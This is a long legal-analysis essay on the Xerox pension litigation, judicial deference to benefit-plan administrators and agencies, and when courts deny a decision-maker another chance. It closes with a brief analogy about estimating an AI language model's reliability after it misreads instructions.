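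Pooler was also concerned because Becker's deduction lowered the minimum that the pension formula guarantees, leaving a rehired employee with more of the risk of a poor market. She accepted that an employer may write a plan that treats rehired employees worse than new ones, but Xerox's plan contained no such term.

She also objected that no provision set out Becker's method. The interest rates he relied on were for converting the two accounts into annuities, and the plan did not apply them to old payouts. This objection is less convincing, because no provision set out any other method either, and administrators have discretion largely to fill such gaps. The stronger ground was that Becker's reading could turn a rule against paying twice into a penalty for having previously worked at Xerox, which the plan did not disclose.

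### The word "may" and the missing interest rate

Pooler then assumed that Becker's reading was reasonable and asked whether Xerox had given employees proper notice of it, the question the Supreme Court had left open. She held that Xerox had not, whichever standard of review applied.

The old summaries had warned only that an earlier payout "may" reduce the benefit. Pooler did not see how an employee would know from this that taking money out of an account would lower the result of a formula. The summaries also gave no interest rate, although a higher rate could make the deduction much larger.

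Xerox relied on *McCarthy v. Dun & Bradstreet* (2007), in which the Second Circuit refused to require every summary to explain how an actuarial reduction works. Pooler distinguished that case because the employees there had at least read that their benefit "will be reduced actuarially". Xerox also warned that summaries would become unreadable. Pooler answered that a brief statement or one worked example would have been enough, and that in 1998 Xerox had explained the phantom account, which was no simpler.

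The notice ruling was broader than the facts required. Pooler wrote that *any* reading that necessarily reduced the formula pension would violate the notice rules. Taken literally, that statement would also rule out the nominal offset, which the Second Circuit had upheld in 2008. The employees had no reason to point this out, since they had asked for the nominal offset themselves.

Pooler told Larimer to look first for an equitable remedy for the notice violation. If none was available, Larimer was to enforce a reasonable reading of the plan, without reconsidering notice, and give the administrator's interpretation the "appropriate deference". Xerox's administrator had lost twice over the same clause and could still have received deference for a third reading. Pooler did not discuss whether two errors triggered Roberts's exception for repeated mistakes.

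### The third reading and the motion about bad faith

In October 2014 Larimer asked Xerox for its current interpretation and the employees for a concrete proposal. Xerox submitted another formula with an offset, this time including adjustments that it said would leave no plaintiff worse off than a new employee.

The employees replied with a motion accusing Xerox of bad faith. They argued that Xerox now recognized their right to at least a new employee's pension but still refused to pay it, so a court should give its latest reading no deference. The motion could have tested Roberts's exception for bad faith. The employees had made a related accusation in 2011, that Xerox was deliberately slow to pay what Larimer's 2007 decision required, and had asked for $1,000 a day until it paid. Larimer rejected that accusation, unconvinced that Xerox had acted in bad faith.

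This time Larimer did not decide the question. In *Frommert v. Becker*, on January 5, 2016, he chose an equitable remedy, said he therefore had no need to analyze Xerox's latest reading, and denied the bad-faith motion as moot. He did consider that reading as a possible remedy, but thought it "just as faulty as those that have gone before it" because employees had received no notice of that offset either.

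The move from interpretation to remedy had become easier since *Conkright*. In 2006 the Second Circuit had dismissed the part of the employees' separate claim for equitable relief that concerned benefits, because it thought an ordinary claim under the plan would be adequate. In *CIGNA v. Amara* (2011), the Supreme Court explained that when an employer's documents had misled employees, judges could use traditional equitable remedies such as reformation, in which a court rewrites a contract to correct a mistake.

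Reformation generally requires a mistake by both sides, or a mistake by one side and fraud or inequitable conduct by the other. Larimer held no trial and made no finding of actual fraud. He found Xerox's conduct inequitable because it had disclosed the phantom account only gradually, had turned down employees who asked about their reduced pensions, and had then defended the method for years. Xerox had given up legal ground "grudgingly, block by metaphorical block", generally when a court forced it to. These findings were close to what the employees had alleged in their motion, but Larimer used them to justify rewriting the plan and never asked whether they should also end deference.

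### The new-hire remedy

Larimer ordered the new-hire remedy, which ignored the earlier payout and years of service. He considered the payout full compensation for those years.

By then each of the other methods had run into an objection from at least one court:

| Method | Why the courts did not use it for these employees |
|---|---|
| Phantom account | Xerox had not properly added it to the plan before rehiring them |
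| Fixed-interest offset | It was unreasonable, and employees had no proper notice of it |
| Nominal offset | It ignored the time value of money |
| Deducting the pension earned on first leaving | Larimer saw it as another attempt to interpret the plan, and the Second Circuit thought it too ignored the time value of money |
| Full credit with no deduction | It would have paid employees twice for their first period |

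The employees complained that the new-hire remedy let Xerox recover "veteran talent at rookie prices". They had a point, since the remedy removed the advantage of having early years counted at a later salary. But both sides had at times accepted something like it. Xerox had offered new-hire treatment as a fallback in 2006, and its lawyer told Larimer in 2014 that Xerox would agree to it if the employees wanted it.

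Xerox still had to compensate employees for late payment. In a second opinion under the same name, *Frommert v. Becker* (2016), Larimer considered what interest to add. The employees wanted New York's statutory rate of 9 percent and an extra lump sum equal to 25 percent of their benefits. Xerox suggested a federal rate of 0.66 percent. Larimer refused the lump sum and chose the prime rate, a benchmark for bank lending, because employees who were paid late might have had to borrow.

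The prime rate was then 3.5 percent, and the Second Circuit later cited that figure when describing the award. But Larimer had ordered Xerox to use the historical rates from the date of each employee's distribution until January 5, 2016. The rate had been 3.25 percent for the seven years before December 2015.

According to Xerox, 23 employees had taken benefits in 2009 under the nominal offset and received more than the new-hire remedy would give them. Larimer had refused to make them pay back the difference. Another 47 had retired between 2009 and 2015 under the administrator's approach, and Xerox conceded that they had generally received too little. Fifteen were still working at Xerox when Larimer ordered the new remedy.

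In December 2016, Larimer also ordered Xerox's side to pay the employees' lawyers about $4.7 million in fees and $174,000 in costs, according to the docket in Justia's *Frommert, et al v. Conkright, et al* (2000). An award that large might make other administrators more careful, though this one came almost eleven years after the Second Circuit rejected the phantom account.

### The 2019 decision and the time it took

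The employees appealed for a larger award, and on January 14, 2019, the Second Circuit affirmed both the remedy and the interest. Judge Raymond Lohier wrote that every method had proved imperfect. He acknowledged that both sides had originally expected a method that counted all the years of service and then subtracted the earlier payout, which the new-hire approach did not do. But he concluded that the approach was within the range of choices open to Larimer. The court deferred to the trial judge's choice, as it had in 2008.

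The two sides had partly switched positions. Xerox had insisted at the Supreme Court that the dispute was about interpreting the plan, and now the employees argued that Larimer should have interpreted it, since that might have produced a better result for them. Lohier answered that a judge who finds an appropriate equitable remedy does not have to interpret the plan, and noted that the employees had told Larimer much the same in 2014.

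The administrator's second reading failed, but *Conkright* still affected what the employees received, probably by reducing many of their pensions. The notice ruling excluded Xerox's methods, and Roberts's criticism of the nominal offset led to the exclusion of the method the employees had won with in 2007. Lohier acknowledged that Roberts had not been discussing equitable remedies, but thought the criticism was "reason enough" to rule out the nominal offset.

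Later events also count against Roberts's prediction that deference would have shortened the case. Larimer deferred in 2011, but the Second Circuit did not issue its final decision on the remedy until more than seven years later, almost nine years after *Conkright*. If the Supreme Court had affirmed in 2010, the nominal offset would have stood and the main dispute about method would have ended.

Deference was not responsible for the whole delay. The notice problem came from Xerox's documents and would have troubled any judge who wanted to charge interest, whether or not Becker had proposed it. If the Supreme Court had told the lower courts to find the best reading for themselves, they might have adopted something like the fixed-interest offset and then faced the same objection. The parties also spent three years after the 2016 decision arguing over a remedy that no longer involved deference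 to the administrator. The case shows that deference can fail to shorten a lawsuit, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Employees outside the lawsuit

While these appeals continued, the administrator kept using the phantom account for some rehired employees who had not joined the *Frommert* suit. Robert Testa left Xerox in 1983 with about $30,000, returned in 1985 and retired in 2008. In January 2009, three years after the Second Circuit rejected the phantom account, he learned that Becker had applied it to his pension. Testa sued in 2010.

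Testa lost in the Second Circuit's *Testa v. Becker* (2018). Judge Debra Ann Livingston held that the six-year period for claiming benefits had begun when Xerox explained the phantom account in its 1998 summary, so Testa's time had run out in 2004. The summary had come too late to change the pension terms of people Xerox had already rehired, but it was clear enough to start the six-year period for their claims. Anyone in Testa's position would have had to sue before the Second Circuit held in 2006 that Xerox could not apply the method to employees like him.

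Testa also argued that Becker had breached his duty to participants by ignoring the 2006 decision. Larimer had agreed with Testa, relying on a statement in that decision that the phantom account "may not be applied" to employees rehired before the 1998 summary. Livingston read the statement as deciding only the claims of the people who had sued, because the court had refused in the same opinion to bar the method for everyone. A federal regulation requires plans to treat similarly situated claimants consistently, but she held that employees who sued on time were not similarly situated to those who did not. She cited *Conkright* for the importance of predictable liabilities, and reasoned that administrators could not plan if they had to search opinions for sentences that future litigants might quote.

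Larimer applied *Testa* to other employees the following year. Some of the plaintiffs in *Kunsman et al v. Sally Conkright Et Al* (2019) had asked to join the *Frommert* appeal, but the Second Circuit refused in 2005, partly because they had not shown that the existing plaintiffs would fail to protect their interests. They sued separately in February 2008, and Larimer dismissed the case because their time to sue had already expired. He wrote in a footnote that Xerox's side had "rarely if ever changed their behavior" until both sides had exhausted every avenue.

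Xerox laid off Kathy McElwaney in September 1985, paid her roughly $6,500 and rehired her only about seven weeks later. In 2015 she learned that the administrator now valued that payout at nearly $103,000, which implies growth of about 9.5 percent a year, and would deduct the larger sum. In *McElwaney v. Becker et al*, decided on September 4, 2019, Larimer also dismissed her claim as too late.

Xerox's rehired employees ended up having their benefits calculated by at least four methods. The new-hire remedy covered most of the *Frommert* plaintiffs, though 23 of them had already received benefits under the nominal offset. The *Miller* plaintiffs in California got an actuarial deduction, and Xerox could still apply the phantom account to people who had signed releases or sued too late. Deference to Becker's second reading could have removed some of these differences, but not those caused by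 releases and deadlines.

*Testa* also makes Breyer's warning about "one free shot" more serious. An administrator whose first reading fails in court may have to recalculate only the pensions of the people who sued in time, and can keep the savings from everyone else's, even if every judge who later examines the reading would find it unreasonable.

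## When do courts stop giving a decision-maker another chance?

Xerox's administrator lost twice over the same clause. Roberts had suggested that repeated errors might show an administrator to be "too incompetent," but no court in the case ruled on whether two errors were enough to end deference. Judges in other benefit cases have dealt with administrators who erred more than once, and judges who review government agencies face the same problem far more often.

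A judge who finds that an administrator made an error can send the claim back or decide it herself. If she sends it back and the employee later sues again, she must also choose how much deference to give the new decision. In the Xerox litigation, these questions arose together because Becker offered his second interpretation in the lawsuit itself. Most courts decide them separately, so an administrator can get another chance to decide the claim but lose deference on the new decision.

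### One error after *Conkright*

Lower courts quickly adopted the main rule. Health Plan Law's *People make mistakes. Even administrators of ERISA plans*, a survey of early rulings, quotes *Goletz v. Prudential* (2010). Goletz argued that the Third Circuit should review Prudential's next decision de novo because a trial court had already faulted the insurer's handling of the case. The Third Circuit held that Goletz had waived the argument, and added that the Supreme Court had "all but rejected" it. A federal trial court in Tennessee wrote the same year that deference remains even when the administrator makes a mistake.

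Cases like these extend the rule beyond the question Roberts was writing about, which was what a pension clause means for everyone it covers. His best argument was that one plan should not mean different things in different states. That argument has much less force in the many benefit suits that depend on whether one person is too ill to work, because a judge who decides that question herself does not give the plan a second meaning.

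Administrators who kept deference could still lose. In *Salomaa v. Honda* (2011), the Ninth Circuit recited the "single honest mistake" rule and then ruled against the plan, over a strong dissent. Courts also applied Roberts's opening line, "People make mistakes," beyond questions of deference. The Seventh Circuit quoted it in *Young v. Verizon* (2010), where a drafting error would have given pensioners more than they had expected. The court let Verizon correct the plan through reformation, the remedy that Larimer later used against Xerox.

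One early ruling did cite the remark about incompetence. On April 12, 2010, nine days before the Supreme Court decided *Conkright*, a magistrate judge in Oregon issued an opinion in *Lafferty v. Providence Health Plans*. Providence, the insurer, asked him to reconsider, arguing that *Conkright* had changed the law. He answered that it had only confirmed existing law, under which an administrator could lose deference by acting unfairly or dishonestly, or by being too incompetent. He added that *Lafferty* was in any event "not a case about a single mistake", because there were irregularities throughout Providence's internal review.

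*Lafferty* is weak evidence that repeated errors end deference in practice. The magistrate judge ruled before Roberts wrote the remark, and he relied mainly on an older Ninth Circuit decision about procedural irregularities. Roberts was also discussing several wrong readings of the same plan provision, whereas Providence erred in how it reviewed a claim. A judge who wants to stop deferring can usually find easier grounds than an administrator's incompetence, as a long dispute in Connecticut illustrates.

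### An insurer that repeated its errors

Haley Spears was an administrative assistant at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. She stopped working in September 2008 because of severe migraines and other symptoms, some of which her doctors attributed to Lyme disease. To qualify for long-term benefits, she had to be disabled throughout a six-month "elimination period" that ended on March 27, 2009. The insurer, Liberty Life, paid her short-term benefits for the first part of that period and then decided she was no longer disabled.

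*Spears v. Liberty Life Assurance Company of Boston*, a 2019 decision from the federal district court in Connecticut, describes two rounds of litigation. In the first, Judge Vanessa Bryant deferred to Liberty because the policy gave it sole discretion and she saw no stalling that would justify stricter review, but she still found its decision arbitrary and capricious in March 2015. Liberty had asked one reviewing doctor only about Spears's condition from April 23, 2009, onward, which was after the elimination period had ended. It had asked others mostly whether she really had Lyme disease, although the plan required only that her symptoms prevent her from working.

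Bryant sent the claim back and instructed Liberty to consider whether Spears was disabled, whatever the diagnosis, and to explain why it had found her disabled for only part of the period. Liberty also had to ask its doctors relevant questions and use people who had not worked on the decision under appeal.

On remand, one of Liberty's doctors again focused on whether Spears had Lyme disease. Liberty again discounted headaches and pain that no laboratory test could confirm, and it refused benefits in June 2016. When Spears appealed, Liberty assigned the appeal to the consultant who had just turned her down and sent the file to the same four doctors, who had little reason to agree with her criticisms of their own reports. Liberty refused benefits again in May 2017.

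In September 2019 Bryant wrote that the insurer "seems to have learned nothing from" her order. She reviewed the new refusal de novo because, according to a summary on BenefitsLink (2019), Liberty had missed the deadlines that applied on remand, taking sixteen months to decide. The dates in the opinion suggest a little over fourteen. Eleven years after Spears first stopped work, Bryant found her disabled and ruled in her favor instead of sending the claim back a second time.

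Liberty both decided claims and paid them. When it repeated its errors despite Bryant's instructions, she took this as evidence that the conflict of interest had affected the outcome, not as a sign of incompetence. Under *Glenn*, a conflict counts for more when the circumstances suggest that it influenced the decision, so a judge can give weight to earlier errors without invoking Roberts's exception. The repetition was also easy to prove, because Bryant's 2015 order had told Liberty exactly what was wrong and she could compare the second refusal with her instructions line by line.

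Courts in the Second Circuit can also review a benefits decision de novo because the administrator missed a deadline or otherwise broke the federal claims rules. *Guardian Life Loses Loper Bright Argument in Disability Pay Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that an insurer in a New York case challenged this practice by citing *Loper Bright*, but Judge Jennifer Rochon held that the end of deference to agencies had not called the practice into question. An administrator can therefore lose deference for how it handled a claim even if nobody has yet rejected its reading of the plan.

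### A decision with no reading behind it

Deference also assumes that the administrator has interpreted something. Clyde Rombach worked for a plumbing contractor as a foreman and project manager, then left the union when he was promoted to senior project manager. In 2016 he applied for early retirement benefits while still in that job. His pension fund suspended the benefits under a clause covering retirees who work "in a trade or craft utilized in the industry". It explained that his position "is a trade/craft utilized in the construction industry".

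Krause (2025), writing for the Third Circuit in *Rombach v. Plumbers Local Union No. 27 Pension Fund*, called this a tautology. The plan gave its administrator power to interpret, and "trade or craft" was ambiguous, so the court would have deferred to a reasonable reading. But the administrator did not explain its decision or say what it took the words to mean. It therefore forfeited deference, and the court reviewed the question de novo.

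The fund did not define "trade or craft" until its appeal brief, where it said the phrase meant "occupation". Krause refused to defer to a rationale that appeared nowhere in the record of the original decision. She also thought the reading was unreasonable, because the clause separately required the retiree to work in an industry whose employees the plan covered. Anyone employed in an industry has an occupation, so the fund's reading would make the "trade or craft" requirement redundant. Dictionaries from around 1999, when the plan took effect, mostly tied a trade or craft to manual or artistic skill, and Rombach worked in an office.

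The second half of that reasoning means the loss of deference probably did not change the result. *Rombach* is also nonprecedential, so it does not bind later panels. But it raises a difficulty for *Conkright*, which Krause did not cite. Becker's fixed-interest offset first appeared in an affidavit during a lawsuit, and the Supreme Court said Larimer should have deferred to it. The fund's reading also first appeared during a lawsuit, but the Third Circuit did not defer to it.

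The two cases can be reconciled. The fund was defending a past decision with a reason it had not given at the time, while Becker was proposing how to calculate benefits after a court had thrown out the old method and asked for a new one. An administrator who wants deference for a fallback reading therefore needs a chance to decide again, which usually means persuading the court to send the case back. The plumbers' fund first asked for that on appeal, and the Third Circuit held that it had forfeited the argument by not raising it in the trial court.

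### Sending the claim back or paying it

Courts often return a claim to an administrator that asks for it in time. The Tenth Circuit (2023) agreed with a trial judge that the defendants in one benefits suit had violated ERISA, which left open whether the plan owed the money. It reversed the judge's award and ordered the claims returned to the defendants "for proper consideration".

In 2015 the Seventh Circuit reviewed a pension plan that could not properly explain how it had calculated a retiree's benefit. The trial judge had found the plan's figure arbitrary and awarded the retiree the amount he asked for. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Reilly v. Continental Casualty Co* (2015), the appeals court reversed because the retiree had not shown that a proper calculation could produce only his figure.

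Maria, the retiree in the earlier "final pay" example, would struggle to meet this test. Once a court rejects the career-average reading, three reasonable readings remain, and she cannot show that the plan requires any one of them. She could meet the test if the court's reasons for rejecting the career average also ruled out two of those three readings.

In the Ninth Circuit, whether an administrator gets another chance depends on the kind of error it made. The court generally lets an administrator that misread the plan apply the correct terms, but one whose decision went against the evidence gets no "second bite at the apple", a phrase that *Second Bite at the Denial Apple* (2022) quotes from one of the court's opinions. The distinction makes sense where the facts are already in the file. If an insurer misunderstood what "disabled" means, nobody has yet compared the medical evidence with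 the right definition, but if it understood the definition and ignored the evidence, another look would repeat a comparison the judge has already made.

That approach can still end in a second refusal. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pannebecker v. Liberty Life Assurance Co* (2008), decided before *Conkright*, Liberty, which later turned down Spears, had stopped paying a claimant after more than three years. A trial judge held that Liberty had misconstrued the plan and told it to identify specific sedentary jobs she could do. Liberty did that analysis, refused her again, and won in court. *Second Bite at the Denial Apple* argues that this happens frequently and that claimants who have already won in court suffer financially and emotionally while they start over. But a second refusal does not by itself mean the approach failed. Liberty gave Pannebecker's claim the analysis that its first decision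 lacked, and the courts agreed with the result, whereas it repeated its old analysis when it reconsidered Spears's claim.

Courts sometimes refuse to give a decision-maker another chance because of the kind of error it made. In the Seventh Circuit's *Holmstrom v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.* (2010), the insurer had used the medical evidence selectively and kept changing what it wanted the claimant to prove. The court called this "repeated moving of the targets" and reinstated her benefits retroactively. The trial judge had described the case as close even under deferential review, so the shifting demands may have been decisive. When an administrator changes its requirements each time a claimant meets them, a judge has good reason to expect it to change them again after a remand.

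### Deference reaches investment decisions

While courts have developed these limits case by case, two appeals courts have extended deference to a new area. Bibas (2026) wrote the Third Circuit's June decision in *In re Quest Diagnostics ERISA Litigation*, a suit by employees who thought their 401(k) plan had kept two poor investments on its menu. (A 401(k) is a retirement account in which each worker chooses among funds the plan's managers have selected.) The managers had met quarterly, hired outside advisers, questioned the fund companies and put one of the funds on a watch list. Bibas upheld the judgment for Quest mainly because that process was prudent, regardless of the funds' returns.

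The question of deference arose from the employees' second argument, that the plan's written investment policies had obliged the managers to drop the funds. But the policies provided only that the managers "may" remove a fund, and that no single factor was decisive. Bibas acknowledged that he had no law directly on point, borrowed the trust principle behind *Firestone*, and found that the managers had not abused their discretion.

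The Seventh Circuit went further in July, in *Rush v. GreatBanc Trust Company*. A former vice president of a printing company challenged its sale for $265 million. An employee stock ownership plan had owned the whole company, and he thought the plan's trustee should have held out for more. He argued that courts should defer only when a trustee has to balance one group of participants against another, and that here every shareholder wanted the highest price. The court disagreed. It held that an ERISA fiduciary's decisions receive deference where there is no conflict of interest, and this plan gave its administrator "sole and absolute discretion".

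Groom Law Group, a benefits law firm, reads the two decisions together as requiring deference whenever a plan gives a fiduciary discretion over investments. That fits *Rush* better than *Quest*. Bibas reviewed the managers' meetings, reports and reasons for himself, without deferring, when he asked whether their process was prudent. Groom also expects the standard to matter at the start of a lawsuit, because employees may now have to allege facts that would amount to an abuse of discretion before they can obtain any evidence. It predicts they will try to avoid this by alleging a conflict.

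Courts treat a fiduciary's conflict of interest differently in benefits claims and investment cases. Under *Glenn*, a conflict is only one factor in reviewing a benefits decision, but under *Rush*, a court can defer to an investment decision only if the fiduciary had no conflict. Neither case concerned a fiduciary whom a court had already corrected, so nobody yet knows whether a "single honest mistake" rule will apply in investment cases. The need for one is less obvious there because the sale of a company happens once, while a pension clause has to be interpreted again for the next retiree.

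### Why judges return errors to agencies

Courts have an older and stronger habit of sending bad decisions back when they review government agencies. The classic source of this habit is a dispute over the reorganization of a utility holding company in the 1930s and 1940s. Some of the company's managers had bought its preferred stock during the reorganization. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other holders could, and made them give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest. The Commission said settled judicial rules about managers' duties required this.

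In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the judicial rules did not support the commission's order. The government suggested other reasons that might support it, based on the commission's experience with reorganizations, but the Court would not consider them. A judge may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave, because otherwise the judge would be guessing at a policy choice that Congress had assigned to the agency. The case went back to the commission, which issued the same order, this time giving its own experience as the reason, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

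The objection to after-the-fact reasons that Krause applied to the plumbers' fund comes from *Chenery*. In agency law, though, the objection normally leads to a second chance. The agency cannot win with its lawyers' new argument, but it can officially adopt that argument and return to court. The managers in *Chenery* won in the Supreme Court but still lost their shares. Lawyers for employees have the same complaint about plan administrators, and Stris came close to making it when he criticized Becker's second method.

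The Court restated the rule in *INS v. Ventura* (2002). A Guatemalan man had sought asylum, saying that guerrillas had threatened him over his political opinions. The Board of Immigration Appeals held that politics was not the reason for the threats. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It also decided whether conditions in Guatemala had improved enough for him to return safely, a question the board had not decided. Both sides had asked the court to let the board decide that question first. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing argument. It said that, except in rare circumstances, a court should return such a question to the agency, which can gather current evidence, apply its expertise and make a decision for the court to review.

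*Ventura* is the easier of the two cases to defend. The board had not decided anything about conditions in Guatemala, so it had not shown that it would decide badly. The commission in *Chenery* had already decided the question that went back to it, and got it wrong. Breyer drew the same distinction among trustees in his *Conkright* dissent. The justification for the commission's second chance was the belief that Congress wanted it, not a court, to decide how managers should behave during a reorganization. A court could believe that without being especially confident in the commission's next decision.

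In *Food Marketing Institute v. ICC* (1978), a federal appeals court in Washington warned that an agency reconsidering a decision may be so committed to its first result that it merely looks for better reasons to support it. The court still sent errors back to agencies, but said it would check that the reconsideration was genuine. Bryant's comparison of Liberty's two refusals was such a check.

### The Social Security exception

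Social Security disability claims test courts' willingness to give a decision-maker another chance more than any other kind of case. A claimant who cannot work may wait years for a hearing, win in court, and then have to wait for another hearing. The governing statute also gives judges more discretion than immigration law does. It lets them reverse the agency's decision "with or without remanding the cause for a rehearing", so they can order the agency to pay benefits without holding another hearing.

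In *Benecke v. Barnhart* (2004), a Social Security administrative law judge had rejected a disability claim from a woman with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain and that doctors diagnose largely from what patients report. The trial court found that the agency had discounted her testimony and her doctors' opinions without good reason, and sent the case back for more proceedings. The Ninth Circuit instead ordered the agency to pay benefits, because her file already established that she could not hold even a sedentary job. The court wrote that letting the agency try again on that record would create an unfair "heads we win; tails, let's play again" system.

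Ten years later, in *Garrison v. Colvin* (2014), the Ninth Circuit set three conditions for ordering benefits instead of remanding. First, the record must be complete, so that further hearings would serve no useful purpose. Second, the agency must have given legally inadequate reasons for rejecting some of the evidence. Third, the agency would have to find the claimant disabled if it accepted that evidence as true. Even when all three are met, a judge may remand if the record as a whole raises serious doubt that the claimant is disabled. Later in 2014, in *Treichler v. Commissioner*, the same court emphasized that remand remains the normal course and declined to order benefits because the evidence still conflicted.

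The third condition is controversial because it treats testimony as true when the agency has only failed to explain properly why it disbelieved the claimant. A claimant may have exaggerated even if the official who said so wrote a poor opinion. The Ninth Circuit's answer is partly that officials have a reason to write a careful rejection the first time if they know a careless one may lead straight to an award. This is Breyer's "free shot" argument applied to a government office. The argument is stronger against an agency than it would have been against Xerox, because the same officials decide thousands of claims and see what courts do with them.

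None of the *Garrison* conditions requires more than one error. Other courts have given more weight to repeated errors, with mixed results. In *Wilder v. Apfel* (1998), the Seventh Circuit had already sent a claim back to the agency once. When the agency again rejected it on weak grounds, the court ordered benefits, citing the agency's "obduracy". But in *Briscoe v. Barnhart* (2005), the same court said that obduracy is not a ground for awarding benefits and that the evidence in the record has to show the disability.

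*Briscoe* seems right about what a claimant is owed. The agency's stubbornness may be a reason to distrust it, but Congress limited the program to people who cannot work, and the agency's stubbornness does not make a claimant eligible. In *Morales v. Apfel* (2000), the Third Circuit took repeated proceedings into account without using an award of benefits to penalize the agency. The claim had gone on for ten years and through two remands, and the court ordered benefits partly because the record was unlikely to change after so many hearings. On that view, earlier attempts matter because they leave little for another attempt to add.

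### How often a second chance changes the result

Remands are easier to defend because agencies do not always reach the same result again. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, studied decisions that federal appeals courts sent back to agencies in the mid-1980s. They found that challengers obtained major changes in the agency's position in roughly 40 percent of the cases.

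Supporters and critics of remand can both cite that number. Two in five challengers got something substantial, so agencies did not always reissue their old orders. The other three won in court but got minor changes or none. The figure does not show which of the second decisions were correct. *Chenery* would count as a case with no change, yet the Supreme Court found the commission's second order lawful. Some unchanged decisions will have been right all along but badly explained, and some agencies may have changed course because they were tired of litigating.

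The estimate is also more than thirty-five years old and covers many kinds of agency. It would be a poor guide to how disability insurers behave, because agency officials do not usually pay claims out of the employer's funds. In benefit-plan cases, some administrators pay after remand and others refuse again, but published opinions leave out those who pay and never return to court. A collection of second refusals will therefore make remand look worse than it is.

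### What *Loper Bright* took from agencies

Until 2024 an agency could also get a second chance at interpreting a statute. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, if a court rejected an agency's reading as unreasonable, the agency could offer another, which the court had to accept if it was reasonable. *Conkright* preserved the same arrangement for plan administrators. *Loper Bright* abolished it for agencies by six votes to three. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how courts review agencies, which requires judges to decide all relevant questions of law.

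Agencies can still try to persuade courts. Wells explains that courts may now look to *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), under which the weight of an agency's view depends on its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency over time. The consistency factor would hurt an agency in Becker's position, because a fallback reading adopted only after losing is by definition inconsistent with what the agency said before. Under *Conkright*, by contrast, a court owes a fallback reading the same deference as the first.

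An agency can still win a case after losing deference. In 2022 the Labor Department issued a rule on when retirement plan managers may consider environmental, social and governance factors in choosing investments. A Texas judge upheld the rule in 2023 by deferring under *Chevron*. After *Loper Bright*, the Fifth Circuit told him to reconsider it without deference, and he upheld it again in February 2025. *Loper Bright* also left in place earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*. Its main effect on second chances is that a judge who rejects an agency's reading no longer has to ask the agency for another one. The agency may still get the case back to apply the judge's reading to the facts, as *Ventura* would require.

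Public agencies and private administrators differ less than Wells suggests. Under *Chevron*, courts treated ambiguity in a statute as an implied grant of power to the agency, but under *Firestone* they defer to a plan administrator only when the plan expressly grants discretion. The Court in *Loper Bright* said that when a statute gives an agency discretion, judges should respect the grant, police its limits and check that the agency reasoned properly. A clause authorizing Xerox's administrator to construe the plan looks much more like that kind of grant than like an ambiguity in a statute.

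Trial courts have begun to apply this part of *Loper Bright* to employee benefits. Employers sued over health-plan surcharges for smokers argued that judges could now disregard the Labor Department's rules on them. In one case Wells describes, a Virginia judge rejected that argument because Congress had expressly authorized such rules. Congress was similarly explicit in authorizing the department's rules on claims procedure, including the deadlines that Liberty missed.

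Agencies and benefit plans still differ in who grants the discretion. Congress gives power to an agency that it does not run and whose budget it controls. An employer writes the plan and often gives the power to interpret it to its own officer or to an insurer that will pay the claims. The American Benefits Council has asked the Labor Department to write *Firestone* deference into its regulations, and Wells suggests that the department publish model language for employers to put in their plans. Either step would make grants of discretion clearer and more common, but no more independent of the party that benefits. In this respect, therefore, the case for limiting second chances is stronger for plans than for agencies.

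### Four reasons for stopping

Bad faith is the least disputed reason for ending deference and among the hardest to prove. Roberts, Breyer and the trust-law treatises all accepted it. Yet Larimer avoided the question when the Xerox employees raised it, and Bryant ruled against Liberty based on its deadlines and its conflict of interest. Judges seem to prefer grounds they can establish from the documents, such as an insurer sending an appeal to the person who refused the claim, which breaks a rule regardless of the insurer's motive.

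Courts disagree about what repeated error proves, which weakens it as a reason to deny another chance. It may suggest incompetence, as Roberts thought, that a conflict of interest influenced the decision, as Bryant concluded, or that there is nothing left to find out, as in *Morales*. The inference is strongest when a court has identified the error and the decision-maker makes it again. Two unrelated mistakes in a long and complicated plan would be much weaker evidence. Becker's second method failed partly for the same lack of notice as his first, but no court had told him beforehand that the objection also applied to fixed interest.

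Of the four reasons to deny a decision-maker another chance, a settled record has the clearest logic. If the facts are complete and only one lawful answer remains, another decision would only add delay, and a judge can supply the answer without taking over anyone's discretion. *Reilly* and *Garrison* both come close to this test, though one concerned a private pension and the other a public program. The test doesn't depend on the decision-maker's character. A court may therefore keep deferring to an administrator it has little reason to admire when several reasonable answers remain, because someone has to choose among them and the plan gives that choice to the administrator.

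Delay is usually only one of a court's reasons for refusing a decision-maker another chance. A missed deadline can end deference by itself in the Second Circuit, but most courts do not award a benefit just because a case has taken too long, though delay makes them less willing to send the claim back again. Part of the problem is that the claimant generally bears the cost of waiting, and courts can change that without deciding the claim. In *Pannebecker*, the Ninth Circuit let Liberty keep its power to decide again and upheld its second refusal, but held that the insurer owed benefits for the years between its wrongful termination and its first proper decision.

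## What does one misreading show about an AI system's next reading?

Roberts treated one honest mistake about a long and complicated plan as weak evidence of how the administrator would read it next. People now give written instructions to AI systems, which sometimes misread them. *Conkright* does not concern AI, so the comparison is only an analogy. But researchers can test Roberts's assumption on an AI system, which no court could do with Xerox's administrator. They can run the same system thousands of times, plant an error in its record and measure what it does next.

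The systems in these tests are language models, programs that produce text piece by piece by predicting what follows the text they receive. During a conversation, that text includes the model's own earlier answers, so a misreading can affect later answers. The model's behavior also depends on its weights, the numbers its developer sets by training. Every copy of a model has the same weights, which normally stay fixed until the developer trains it again.

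### How far one error should move an estimate

One simple estimate of an interpreter's reliability is the share of its past readings that were good. This table uses invented records to show how one more error changes that estimate.

| Earlier record | Estimate before | Estimate after one more error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 1 bad | 50% | 33% |
| 9 good, 1 bad | 90% | 82% |
| 18 good, 2 bad | 90% | 86% |
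| 180 good, 20 bad | 90% | just under 90% |

If *g* of an interpreter's *n* readings were good, another error lowers the estimate of its reliability from *g*/*n* to *g*/(*n* + 1). The drop is small when *n* is large, so Roberts's view suits an interpreter with a long record. If the record is short, a single mistake, even an honest one, should change that estimate a good deal.

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. Each reading is like drawing a marble from a bag and putting it back. A bad draw is evidence of what the bag contains but doesn't change the contents. The arithmetic also assumes that every reading in the record is a separate draw. Xerox's administrator applied the phantom account to about a hundred employees, but this should count as one error because it came from a single misreading.

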